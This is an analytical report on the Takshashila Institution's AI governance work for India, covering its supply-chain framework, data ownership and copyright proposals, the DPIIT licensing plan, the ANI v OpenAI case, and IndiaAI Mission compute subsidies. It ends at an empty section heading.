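# The Takshashila Institution on AI governance for India

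## Who Takshashila's authors are and how they frame AI governance

The Takshashila Institution is an independent, non-profit centre for public policy research and education in Bangalore, India. Since 2023, a small group of its researchers has published papers on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, public spending and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. They argue, roughly, that the Indian state should worry first about who controls the inputs to AI, and regulate its use lightly except where a mistake could do serious harm.

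The institution was founded in 2010, according to *The Takshashila Institution*, a profile on the donation website Give.do. It teaches policy courses and publishes a journal. It belongs to no political party, but the code of conduct on its *Welcome to Takshashila* page commits everyone associated with it to "put India's national interest first", which explains a good deal about its AI papers.

Those papers come from the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, which also works on semiconductors, critical minerals, open-source technology and advanced computing. Five people wrote the main one. Nitin Pai co-founded the institution and directs it. The Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* page lists Bharath Reddy as an associate fellow, Rijesh Panicker as a fellow and Sridhar Krishna as a senior scholar, but does not list the fifth author, Satya Sahu. Staff research analyst Arindam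 Goswami, assistant programme manager Anwesha Sen and Shobhankita Reddy contributed to later reports.

Takshashila calls its main paper, *A Pathway to AI Governance*, a discussion document, a format for ideas that are still open to change. The first version, published in November 2023 (Reddy, Pai and colleagues, 2023), ended with six questions they had not settled, such as whether India has a good case for building its own AI cloud. Reddy, Pai and colleagues then put the ideas to a roundtable, thanked twelve participants by name, and issued a second version in June 2024 (Reddy, Pai and colleagues, 2024). *State of AI Governance, 2024* (Reddy, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) began an annual series in April 2025, and *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) continued it in February 2026.

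Funding deserves a look, because much of this work concerns the market power of very rich companies. In the Takshashila Institution's *Pay It Forward*, an appeal to roughly 10,000 former students, the institution states that tuition does not cover its full costs and that it does not tailor research to donors' preferences. It asks alumni to give every year for five years. Its website has a separate section for key donors. The 2026 annual report is less help on this point: under "Acknowledgements and Disclosure", Goswami and colleagues disclose their use of NotebookLM, Claude and Grammarly for analysis and copy-editing, and nothing about money. (Google makes NotebookLM and Anthropic makes Claude. The previous year's report had scored both companies on their governance.)

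### Four stages and five values

Reddy and colleagues divide the making of AI into four stages: data, computation, models and applications. Developers use data and computation to build models, and applications run on those models. One of their examples, a tool that screens for oral cancer, needs labelled images, processors, a model trained on the images, and software that a clinic can run. They apply the same four stages to narrow systems like this one and to general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

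Across the four stages, they want policy to serve five values. The first is human flourishing, for which they favour AI that extends what workers can do over AI that replaces them. The second is democracy. AI could make government quicker and give officials fewer chances to extract bribes and favours, but it could also help a state watch its citizens and silence dissent. The third is a stable global order, which they define narrowly as protecting a state's own interests while the world order shifts. For India, that requires several sources for the building blocks of AI and no adversary with an overwhelming military lead in it. The last two are competition and planetary sustainability, the latter because large models use a lot of electricity and water.

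A country might want four of the five values for their own sake, but the case for competition is that it brings innovation, wider access and more choice. The authors do not rank the five values, which can conflict. For example, a new data centre in India may make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers but also strain the local water supply.

### Who owns how much of the chain

The authors define vertical integration as one company controlling more than one stage of production or distribution. They describe three scenarios, with market examples from 2023 and 2024.

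Google is an example of full integration. It designs its own chips, runs a cloud business, holds vast amounts of proprietary data, builds models and puts them into products for web and Android users. Amazon's Bedrock service is a variation on this, a hub where customers can use other companies' models alongside Amazon's own. Microsoft and OpenAI are an example of partial integration. The two companies are closely tied, and OpenAI trains its models on Microsoft's cloud and offers them exclusively through it. In the third scenario, full disaggregation, the data, computing power and model all come from organizations with no close partnership between them. Academics and open-source developers tend to work this way.

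The commercial example of disaggregation is Nvidia, the chip designer, offering its supercomputer as a cloud service through Oracle, Google and Microsoft. This is a strange choice because the authors also use two of those partners as examples of integration, and their appendix puts Nvidia's share of the market for enterprise graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, at 91.4%. A supply chain can be split among separate companies at every stage and still have a near-monopoly at one of them. The scenarios measure how many stages one company owns and don't account for competition within each stage.

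### The case for competition upstream

Reddy and colleagues never lay out their central argument in steps, but it runs like this:

1. An AI application depends on data, computation and a model. A company that lacks access to any of them will struggle to compete.
2. A company that dominates one stage can use its position to keep rivals out of the next.
3. If the markets for data, computing and models are competitive, application developers get cheaper inputs and more to choose from.
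4. So a state that secures competition upstream can leave most of the application stage to the market, and has less to regulate there.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the authors support with examples. GitHub could draw on the vast amount of programmers' code it hosts to build its coding assistant, Copilot. Search companies can collect text from the web more easily than others because websites want to appear in search results and are less likely to slow down a search engine's crawler. Cloud providers typically let customers move data in for free but charge "egress fees" to move it out, which makes leaving expensive. Some of the cloud case is more speculative and concerns what providers could do with restrictive contracts or unfair prices.

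The premise matters more for India than for most places. Indian AI companies mainly build applications, run on foreign clouds and rely heavily on models from companies like Google and Microsoft, so their suppliers may also be their competitors. If Takshashila's authors are right about how exclusion works, it will harm Indian start-ups.

The argument runs into trouble at step four. Upstream competition addresses an economic problem, too few sellers and no way in for newcomers, but most of the harms the authors fear from applications are of another kind: state surveillance, disinformation, and biased systems that decide who gets a job or a loan. Many small companies can sell surveillance software as readily as one large company, and probably at lower prices. The authors also concede that fully open models, which suit the disaggregated supply chain, make controls against misuse harder to enforce.

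Competition may even make some of this worse. Goswami and colleagues write that when speed and safety conflict, AI companies usually choose speed to be first to market. They predict, with high confidence, that a profitability crisis will push some developers of the most advanced models to relax their guardrails to win market share, perhaps by courting users who want sexual content or partisan political talk. They expect "regulatory pushback" to follow. The forecast may be wrong, but it comes from Takshashila's own researchers, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, and it implies that competition between model developers will create work for regulators downstream.

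Reddy and colleagues also ask for a risk-based framework, with stricter treatment of high-stakes applications, so they do not expect competition to solve every problem. This makes their policy more defensible but weakens their argument for relying on competition. Competitive upstream markets would remove one reason to regulate applications, the need to protect small developers from large suppliers, but there is no reason to expect such markets to reduce harmful uses.

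India may not be able to create such markets. The dominant suppliers are foreign, and the main leverage Takshashila's authors see for India is the size of its market, which they think could win better terms from cloud providers. They also accept that if general-purpose models keep improving with size and data, only a few large players will probably build them. In that case, Indian policy cannot create the market described in step three.

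### Why national interest comes before ethics and safety

Reddy and colleagues start by asking how to govern a fast-moving industry so that a country like India gets the benefits, whereas most work on AI governance elsewhere starts from harms such as bias, discrimination and loss of control. They accept that these concerns are important, but chose a different starting point partly because, they argue, plenty of people are already studying the risks and too few are asking how to secure the benefits. They think those benefits could be largest in low-income countries, and that a concentrated market could keep those countries from getting them.

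Another reason is distrust. They think a handful of dominant companies drives the public discussion of AI risk, and that some executives who warn of speculative catastrophe are also asking for regulation, which could entrench the companies that already lead. Economists call this regulatory capture. The worry is fair, but it bears more on the companies' motives than on whether their warnings are correct, since a company can profit from a true warning.

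Geopolitics also shapes how Takshashila's authors frame AI governance. They rely on a paper by Pranay Kotasthane, who chairs the programme, in which he expects trade wars to be technology wars at their core and large technology companies to side with their home governments. India rents its computing from American companies, which gives it a reason to think about supply before ethics. This national-interest framing changes the order in which the authors take up these issues, but it doesn't exclude ethics, since human flourishing and democracy are ethical values and come first on their own list.

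Reddy and colleagues base their hopes for AI in public services on an idea from *In Service of the Republic* (2019), a book on economic policy by Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah. Kelkar and Shah propose that the hardest tasks for a state, such as tax administration, combine many transactions, discretion for officials, high stakes for the individual and some secrecy. Reddy and colleagues reason that AI could ease such tasks by handling the volume and reducing the discretion, so that a state with few capable officials could still deliver decent services.

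That is plausible for volume. It is harder to support for discretion, because someone still decides what the system flags as suspicious and at what threshold, so an official's judgement may move from handling cases to designing the system. The other two features would remain. A wrong tax demand does as much harm when software issues it, and secrecy could grow, since the authors themselves describe powerful AI systems as opaque. This is awkward for their wider scheme, because they expect most from AI in high-stakes state tasks, where their risk-based framework calls for the most caution.

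### What the June 2024 revision changed

Reddy and colleagues added the Kelkar and Shah passage in the second version. It replaced a looser comparison with India's digital payments system, which they had credited in 2023 with letting the country leap ahead by decades. They also dropped two bold suggestions: that AI could simulate policy outcomes and that it could mediate between competing groups.

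Much of the revision similarly scales back earlier claims. In 2023 the authors wrote that a governance framework "must ensure competition at every stage"; in 2024 they wrote that it should create an ecosystem that enables competition. They first said the benefits of public grants for open-source AI greatly outweighed the costs, then that the benefits might justify them. The 2023 summary called for domestic capacity in cloud infrastructure and AI chips, while the 2024 summary mentions only the cloud and ties the need to areas with national security implications. The authors strengthened one claim. In 2023 they wrote that cloud providers "might" use data gathered through their platforms to improve their own AI, and in 2024 that providers "already" do so.

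The roundtable also influenced the revision. Participants pointed out that agreeing on standards for public datasets and cleaning the data would take far more work than the first version implied, and that Indian health applications rely on American and British data that may not fit Indian patients. The authors added a long discussion of how much computing power India needs and a seventh open question, on how to reverse the loss of talented people to other countries. They also acknowledged that India's consent-based system for sharing personal data does not suit training models. They did not change the passage on upstream competition.

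### The annual reports and their predictions

The *State of AI Governance* reports are slide documents that survey countries, companies and international gatherings such as the AI summits. The authors score the United States, the European Union, China and India from 0 to 10 on transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitical considerations, societal wellbeing, and the state's capacity to govern. They acknowledge "some subjectivity" in the scoring. Competition, which was prominent in the earlier paper, has no separate score, but the authors count restrictions on market participation under innovation.

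More unusually, the reports list predictions for the coming year, each with a confidence level, which the authors grade in the next report. Reddy and colleagues made eleven in April 2025. In February 2026, Goswami and colleagues judged that six had come true, four had partly come true and one was wrong. The wrong one was that the computing power the government subsidises through its IndiaAI Mission would go underused, but demand proved sufficient.

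| Confidence, April 2025 | Held | Held partly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Few think tanks publish a scorecard of their forecasts, and Takshashila openly acknowledges what it got wrong. Its high-confidence predictions did no better than its moderate-confidence ones, which suggests that the confidence levels carried little information, although eleven predictions are too few to settle that. The grading also has weaknesses. Takshashila predicted that American restrictions on chip sales to China would not escalate, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the newest chips matter less. Restrictions did ease, but mainly for diplomatic and economic reasons, and Takshashila gave itself partial credit. It had also made that prediction with moderate confidence, while the 2026 scorecard records it as high.

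Goswami and colleagues made fifteen predictions for 2026, nine with high confidence, five with moderate and one with low. Three are about India. They expect foreign companies to respond to tax holidays by building data centres there for clients around the world. They also expect models and applications in Indian languages to keep attracting money but few users. With moderate confidence, they predict better efforts to collect and prepare Indian data, whose scarcity they regard as a bottleneck for using AI in the country.

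## Data: ownership, public datasets and copyright

Reddy and colleagues at Takshashila regard scarce Indian data as a bottleneck, but their most ambitious proposal at this stage of the supply chain is about who owns data. They complain that large technology companies treat personal data as exhaust, a by-product of people's use of free email, messaging and video that the companies may collect and keep. They think the resulting silos shut out competitors. They cite the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argues that swapping free data for free services hides what the data is worth, and a 2018 paper he co-wrote with Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and others, which compares the arrangement to an extreme monopsony, a market with only one buyer.

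### A marketplace for personal data

Their remedy is a marketplace, which would work roughly like this:

1. People own the data they generate by using digital services. A company needs their explicit permission to acquire, exploit or sell it.
2. An intermediary handles the permission, so that each person can decide who uses which data and how.
3. The data becomes portable. Someone could send the readings from a fitness tracker to their doctor, for example, who would use them to draw up a health plan.
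4. The marketplace records where each dataset came from and which models later used it, so that an auditor can trace both.

India already has part of this. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) is a general design for sharing personal data with consent, and the Account Aggregator system applies it to finance. Suppose a shopkeeper with accounts at two banks wants a loan from another lender. The lender sends a request through an account aggregator, a company licensed by the central bank to manage consent. The request states which records the lender wants, why, and for how long. If the shopkeeper approves, the two banks send encrypted statements through the aggregator, which cannot read them, and the lender uses them to assess the application. Without such a system, the banks that hold the shopkeeper's history have an advantage over other lenders.

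This is useful, but it falls far short of the marketplace. The paper notes that companies can continue their existing data practices under the system, so the banks keep their copies and can go on using them. Nobody pays the shopkeeper for the data either. Payment would be hard to arrange for AI, because one person's records add very little to a model trained on millions, which leaves an individual with almost no bargaining power. The paper suggests collective ownership for data that arises between people, but its example is New York City requiring Uber and Lyft to disclose the times and places of trips, which is a regulator's order that doesn't involve riders' consent.

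A larger limit is that DEPA suits inference (running a finished model on someone's data) but not training, as the 2024 revision concedes. The revision doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that DEPA ties consent to a stated purpose and period. A lender can delete a bank statement when the period ends, but a developer cannot easily remove one from a model trained on ten million. DEPA would therefore help a small company serve customers with a model it already has, but not build one. Access to data was meant to help smaller developers compete with vertically integrated companies, but the paper offers no mechanism for sharing data for training.

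There is also a privacy risk. The paper lists as a benefit that companies could combine data from phone operators, streaming services and others into a single profile of each user. Such profiles would help new competitors, but the paper also warns against a surveillance state holding them. And someone who badly needs a loan is not in a strong position to refuse a request for their data.

### Opening public datasets

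Reddy and colleagues use the principle of "public money, public data" to argue that the state should let people use datasets with research or commercial value, since taxpayers have paid for them. They want governments to invest in representative datasets, such as labelled medical images from patients with confirmed diagnoses. They also suggest opening the archives of Doordarshan and All India Radio, the state television and radio broadcasters, whose recordings in many languages could improve AI language tools.

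Roundtable participants supported the aim but said it would take more than cleaning the data and agreeing on standards, such as which details to record and how finely. They said staff also need training, and someone has to hold agencies to the agreed practices. They also wanted the state to collect data for specific purposes, not just release what it already has.

The paper proposes a single body covering all sectors, staffed by data scientists and cybersecurity experts. It would write a plan for government data, audit state entities and enforce standards. It would cover only non-personal data and anonymised personal data that poses minimal risk. This addresses accountability, provided the body has real power over other parts of the state. It does less to ensure that data is collected with a purpose in mind, because deciding which scans to label takes medical knowledge that a general data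 body would have to get from elsewhere.

Public money paid for the programmes in the broadcast archives, but some of the songs and films in those programmes may belong to other people. The paper doesn't discuss this additional difficulty.

### The official copyright plan and the case for it

In April 2025 the commerce ministry's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) set up a committee on AI and copyright. Its members came from DPIIT, MeitY (the electronics and IT ministry), the technology industry association Nasscom, the legal profession and universities, according to Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*. On 8 December 2025 the committee published the first part of a working paper, "One Nation, One License, One Payment".

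Under its plan, every AI developer would automatically receive a licence to train on any copyrighted work to which it has lawful access, and rights-holders could not refuse. A new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect royalties and distribute them, even to creators who have not joined it, as LexisNexis (2025) notes. Developers would pay a share of their global revenue, but only after putting a model on the market, The Hindu reported. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, and courts could review them, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026).

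The European Commission's IP Helpdesk explains in *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) that the committee rejected two simpler options: free use, which large technology companies favour, and voluntary licensing, which creators favour. Its members argued that AI depends on human creativity and that the supply of new work will shrink if creators go unpaid, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI, proposes hybrid licensing model*. They also wanted developers of every size to have equal access to data. A start-up could train on the same newspapers and novels as Google without negotiating with anyone, and would owe nothing until it had customers. This would appeal to people who worry about the concentration of data, as Takshashila's researchers do.

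### Takshashila's alternative

Reddy (2026) responded for the institution in *Takshashila Policy Advisory* in February 2026. Reddy calls the aim noble but wants a text-and-data-mining exception, which would let developers copy works in bulk for software to analyse. The exception would cover commercial and non-commercial use of publicly accessible material, unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form such as robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated crawlers should leave alone. Developers would buy licences for works that are behind a paywall or whose owners have opted out. Data cooperatives could pool the works of many small creators, manage their opt-outs and bargain on their behalf.

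The exception comes from Nasscom, which dissented from the committee's plan in August 2025. According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, Nasscom's version covers only training and input processing, and requires lawful access and good faith. Takshashila researchers also backed it in a Deccan Herald op-ed, where they complained that the committee seemed to lack both AI developers and creators. The complaint about developers is odd, because the dissent they quote came from the technology industry's representative on the committee.

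### How well the objections hold

Reddy concedes that the blanket licence would probably help Indian companies that build models, since it gives them data and puts the cost on developers with large revenues. The most important objection is that it could hurt companies that build applications, which make up much more of the Indian industry. If foreign developers withdraw their models to avoid paying royalties or disclosing their training data in detail, these companies will have fewer models to choose from, and AI will spread more slowly through the economy.

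The risk of developers leaving India depends on the royalty rate. A developer might leave over a royalty of a tenth of its global revenue but hardly notice one of a thousandth. Reddy does not consider that a developer might instead stay and raise its prices, which would also hurt application developers. Takshashila's authors have argued that India's market is big enough to win better terms from foreign cloud providers. If so, foreign model developers should also be reluctant to leave.

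Reddy cites the precedent of Canada's law requiring large platforms to pay for links to news, after which "the platforms just turned off the service". That is true of Meta, which blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023. Google also threatened to remove news links, but kept them after agreeing in November 2023 to pay about 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Its money goes to one collective, which divides it among publishers, an arrangement much like the one Reddy opposes. The Canadian case is evidence that some companies will leave and that others threaten to leave as a way of bargaining.

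The administrative objections are stronger. CRCAT would have to check the identities and bank details of the owners of billions of items. Reddy cites a labour welfare fund where 52 billion rupees had piled up without reaching workers. It is also impossible to say how much a given work contributed to a given output. In the op-ed, the Takshashila researchers compare this to finding the grain of sugar that sweetened one bite of Mysore pak, an Indian sweet. The lawyer Rahul Matthan, who took part in the institution's 2024 roundtable, expects much of the revenue to end up in a "black box" from which only established artists could claim a share.

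A data cooperative would have more bargaining power over the total price because it could refuse to sell, and it could negotiate for an entire archive without tracing individual works. But it would have the same trouble dividing its income among its members, so Reddy's comparison with music streaming, where royalties rarely add up to a living wage, counts against both plans. Those royalties come largely from private deals between platforms and record companies.

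Reddy also calls CRCAT a monopsony with the power to distort prices. CRCAT would be the only channel through which creators were paid for training, but the government's committee would set the price, so the risk of a bad price comes from the committee. Another criticism is that "mandatory upfront licensing" hurts start-ups, but this misdescribes the plan, under which developers would pay only after launch.

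Secrecy raises a similar problem. Reddy opposes making developers disclose their training data but would require them to keep rigorous records of where it came from. Reddy would also leave rights-holders to prove infringement, which they could hardly do without seeing those records.

Reddy predicts lawsuits over the rates, and over whether copyright should cover training at all, since a model does not usually compete with any particular work. Another worry is that foreign developers will avoid Indian material and produce models that "don't understand us". But a flat share of revenue gives them little reason to drop only some of that material, because they would still owe the same share. An opt-out could also reduce the Indian data available, if the publishers with the best writing in Indian languages were the first to opt out.

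Some critics would reject both plans. Ambika Aggarwal attacks the licence on the Indian intellectual property blog SpicyIP, asking in *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026) why the committee was so keen to reward an intermediary instead of authors. Reddy notes that the licence could also override authors who want to share their work freely. Members of the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creative industries and individual creators, want developers to ask permission before using their work. The coalition told Australia's prime minister in November that statutory licensing would destroy the market for voluntary licences, and it welcomed Australia's earlier decision to rule out a text-and-data-mining exception.

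### Consent for data, opt-out for books

In 2024 Takshashila also said companies should get explicit permission before using the personal data people generate online. In 2026 Reddy, who co-wrote that recommendation, proposed letting developers use what people write, draw and record unless they object.

One reasonable defence of the difference is that a bank statement is private, whereas a blog post is there for strangers to read. India's 2023 data protection law similarly excludes personal data that people have made public themselves. But another objection in the 2024 case was that companies profit from data without paying the people it comes from. This applies at least as well to a novelist, who worked to produce the text, as to someone whose phone logged a journey. Takshashila has also not explained which rule would apply to the many things that are both personal data and creative work,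 such as a family photograph on a public page.

In 2024 Reddy and colleagues had also warned that copyright rulings against AI companies could create powerful intermediaries that bundle licences and underpay creators. The warning applies to CRCAT, but also to the licensing businesses and cooperatives that Reddy now relies on. Competition between these businesses and cooperatives might stop them from underpaying creators, if creators can easily switch.

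### Where the plan stands in late 2026

The DPIIT plan has stalled. The department extended its consultation to 6 February 2026, and in December 2025 an official promised a second paper, on copyright in AI-generated work, within about two months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights*. By October the committee had gone silent and the paper was still not ready, Hindustan Times reported in *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

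The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in 2024 for training on its articles. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused a temporary ban, finding provisionally that the training fell under an exception for "private or personal use, including research". According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge reasoned that developing a language model would be uneconomic if it required licences from many sources. This reasoning counts against a market of separate licences, but not against a single blanket licence, which is meant to avoid separate negotiations.

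For now the ruling gives developers more than Reddy asked for, because the exception contains no opt-out. Bhalla and Singhal conclude in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms* that publishers will find it much harder to make AI companies buy licences. If the ruling stands, it would also undermine Takshashila's market for data, which depends on owners being able to refuse.

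ANI has appealed. According to Srivastava's *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, it points out that OpenAI already pays publishers such as the Financial Times, and asks what those licences are for if training is free. OpenAI is contesting a different part of the ruling. It wants the court to hold that Indian copyright law does not cover training on servers abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). The court listed the appeal for 5 December 2026. The outcome bears on Reddy's prediction that royalties would drive Indian start-ups to Singapore or the United States, because under the July ruling a company that sells in India cannot escape Indian copyright law by moving its servers. If OpenAI wins, moving them might be enough.

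## Computing power and models: what the state should build or fund

The location and ownership of servers matter for more than copyright. Indian AI companies rely on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold 87% of the market for rented cloud infrastructure, according to the Takshashila paper *Building India's Data Centres* (Sen, 2025).

### Dependence on foreign clouds and on Nvidia

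Reddy and colleagues worry that cloud providers lock in AI developers and that a foreign government could force a provider to hand over Indian data. Providers attract developers with deep discounts, then charge egress fees that make it expensive to move large training sets elsewhere. In 2025 Microsoft suspended cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian investors. Sen cites this as a reason to build computing infrastructure in India.

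Changing cloud provider would not end the dependence on Nvidia. Programmers write software for its graphics processors (GPUs) with CUDA, a platform that Nvidia owns and launched in 2007. Universities taught it, scientists adopted it, and programs written for it are hard to move to other chips. Translation software such as ZLUDA can run them on chips from AMD or Intel, but Nvidia's licence forbids this. A government that buys chips to become more independent will therefore probably buy them from Nvidia.

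### Rules, chips and a national cluster

Reddy and colleagues propose light regulation for cloud providers. An industry-led body would write and enforce codes of conduct, as India's telecom regulator has recommended. The state would also negotiate with foreign providers over taxes, liability and where they store data.

An industry-led code is a weak answer to the problem Takshashila describes. Three companies with 87% of the market would have a lot of influence in any industry-led body, and they have little reason to write a code that makes it cheaper for customers to leave. Takshashila also warns of regulatory capture. A limit on egress fees would be more direct, but Takshashila doesn't propose one.

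They also want "sovereign" computing, meaning clusters of AI chips under Indian control for military and government use, which industry and universities could share. Gujarat has built a similar system for civilian use. In September 2026 it opened a shared GPU service to government departments, institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

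Takshashila is less sure about a public supercomputer on which start-ups would rent time. Nvidia's H100 chips were scarce when the paper was written, and by the time the state had bought enough, competitors abroad might have something faster. A start-up that could only get slower chips would reach the market late. The same objection applies to the cluster Takshashila itself proposes, once start-ups share it. The objection matters less for the military, which needs the newest chips less than it needs chips that nobody can switch off.

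India has many experienced chip designers, and the authors suggest that they create software layers that let developers build AI programs for other chips without CUDA. They admit that the idea needs more study. Even a good alternative would have to win over programmers who already know CUDA. Their suggestion of Indian chips for inference is more practical, because factories could make these with older, cheaper processes, while chips for training would take immense spending over many years. There may also be a market for inference chips: the consultant Abhijeet Kate told the journalist Akshita Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, that over 60% of start-ups asking for subsidised GPUs want them for inference.

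### Open Cloud Compute

In May 2024 People+AI, an initiative of the non-profit EkStep Foundation, launched Open Cloud Compute, a project to create a marketplace of small, independent data centres across India. Customers would be able to choose a data centre by processing power, distance or speed of response. Twenty-four organisations, including AMD, Oracle and Dell, had joined by the time Reddy and colleagues wrote about the project.

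The authors like the idea of a computing network because it could help small providers compete and make it easier for customers to switch. Their doubts come from UPI, India's digital payments system. The single body that runs UPI has limited how many transactions outside apps may handle, which the authors consider misguided, and Google Pay and PhonePe dominate the system anyway. A computing network could similarly end up with a meddling operator and a few large sellers. The authors also ask who would maintain it and whether Amazon and Google could join.

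Scattered small data centres would mostly be useful for inference, because training a large model takes thousands of chips with very fast connections between them.

### Large models or small ones

How much computing power India needs depends on the models it wants to build. *India's Compute Conundrum* (Mohanty and Ranjan, 2024) discussed how to fit computing policy to AI strategy. Mohanty later took part in Takshashila's roundtable, and the June 2024 revision has a section called "The Compute Conundrum". In that section, a state can either build as much capacity as possible in pursuit of artificial general intelligence or build a modest amount for particular uses, such as farming, health and education. Reddy and colleagues complained that India had no reliable measure of its existing capacity or estimate of future demand, but they leaned towards small models.

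Takshashila's researchers doubted that models would keep growing because good training data was limited, larger models seemed to bring diminishing returns and cost more to run, and many businesses only needed acceptable performance. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so an expected slowdown no longer supports the case for small models.

The argument can still rest on cost. The paper cited an estimate of $100 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. At that price, the IndiaAI Mission's computing budget of about $550 million over five years would pay for five or six training runs, and leading models have since become more expensive. The headline figures in Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) put American investment at about fifty times India's.

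Many Indian companies avoid the choice by fine-tuning an open model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Kanishk Agrawal, an IT executive, told Singh that building a language model from scratch is impractical for many start-ups. Fine-tuning gives them much of what a large model can do at a fraction of the cost. Relying on other developers' models is a strategic weakness, though. Goswami and colleagues write that Chinese labs release most of the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An Indian company can keep a model it has downloaded, but the Chinese developer decides whether to release a better one.

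This strengthens the case for Takshashila's proposal for regular public grants to established open-source AI projects, in India or abroad. Participants in the 2024 roundtable wanted the money to go to models for people who need a service but cannot afford it. Meta and Google maintain the main open-source tools for building AI and, as Reddy and colleagues point out, gain influence by doing so. A better candidate for a grant would therefore be a project like BLOOM, a multilingual model built by over 1,000 researchers from more than 70 countries.

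The government prefers to fund Indian models, and has set aside 19% of the IndiaAI Mission's budget for a centre to develop them. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle more than text and eight for small language models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (ANI, 2026). With so many teams sharing the money, none is likely to build a model that matches the leading American ones. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that the subsidised GPUs should go to a few deserving developers, because the benefits of scale compound.

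Takshashila's later work still tends to favour particular uses. Sen recommends AI data centres for specific sectors where necessary, not just more capacity. The institution predicted that Indian-language models would attract money but few users. The money has come, but the prediction about users remains unconfirmed, as ANI counts 62 prototypes and 20 deployed products but gives no user numbers.

### The prediction that failed

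The IndiaAI Mission approves private companies, such as Yotta and E2E, to supply GPUs, and subsidises start-ups, researchers and public bodies that rent them through a government portal. The original plan was for at least 10,000 GPUs, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

In April 2025 Reddy and colleagues predicted with high confidence that this capacity would go underused. They expected too little demand from users eligible for the subsidy, and thought bureaucracy would cause further trouble. In *India's AI compute conundrum*, an article for The Hindu that month, Panicker and Reddy also argued that the government's process for approving suppliers interfered with the market.

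In October the prediction still seemed likely to prove correct. Sen called the portal "severely underutilised", with 144 users in September, and warned that heavy subsidies could keep new suppliers out. But the number of users is weak evidence of underuse, because one developer training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs. Sen also wrote that the portal was underused in August 2025, citing Panicker and Reddy's April article.

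In February 2026 Goswami and colleagues, including Sen, recorded the prediction as wrong. Suppliers were offering 38,000 GPUs, and the government had allocated over ₹1,200 crore (about $145 million; a crore is ten million) to more than 300 users, mostly to train Indian models. Goswami and colleagues considered this "on par" for a five-year computing budget of ₹4,563 crore.

The allocation works out at about ₹4 crore, or $480,000, per user. Most of the money went to training models, and a few developers probably received far more than this average, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user received. The total is 26% of the computing budget. The cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024, so nearly two of its five years had passed, and spending at a steady rate would have reached about 38%. "On par" is therefore a generous description, although new programmes often spend slowly at first.

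A larger problem is that the February figures show allocation, not the share of available GPU-hours that were used. The closest figure to a utilisation rate comes from August 2026, when ANI reported that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. Running 38,000 GPUs for a year would give 333 million GPU-hours, so the sanctioned hours are under 3% of one year's capacity.

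The 9.3 million hours probably leave out most of the computing for the large Indian models, so they don't show that 97% of the capacity is idle. If the ₹1,200 crore had paid for only those hours, each would have cost almost ₹1,300, but Singh gives the subsidised price as about ₹65. Some of the sanctioned hours may also not have been used.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported in October that Indian AI developers were struggling to get chips, memory and power, so overall demand for computing is strong. Yet two weeks earlier, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the Mission's suppliers were looking abroad for customers. Both can be true if the subsidised GPUs come on terms that don't suit Indian companies,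 or if foreign customers pay more.

Kate told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases makes fine-tuning risky. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that the Mission has not fully solved the reliability problem and that many of the GPUs are better suited to inference than to training the most advanced models. Takshashila's researchers seem to have been wrong about demand but at least partly right about friction. They may also have conceded too early, since they had evidence that the government was allocating money but not that the GPUs were being used.

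### What the subsidy leaves out

Computing takes 44% of the Mission's budget, and the platform for public datasets gets 1.9%. This is a strange balance if the shortage of Indian data is the bottleneck, as Takshashila's researchers think. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, uses an analysis by Bharath Reddy to argue that the state should pay for data, because computing gets cheaper without the state's help. The shortages of October 2026 show that this isn't true every year. But private companies worldwide are working to make computing cheaper, and far fewer are collecting speech in minor Indian languages.

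Subsidised computing may also make the state a part-owner of a company it supports. The government was set to take 1–2% of Sarvam, an Indian model developer, in connection with the subsidy, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support*. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15–30 million. Taxpayers would get something back, but the state would have a financial interest in one of the companies competing for its GPUs, which fits badly with Takshashila's emphasis on competition.

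### Data centres and who owns them

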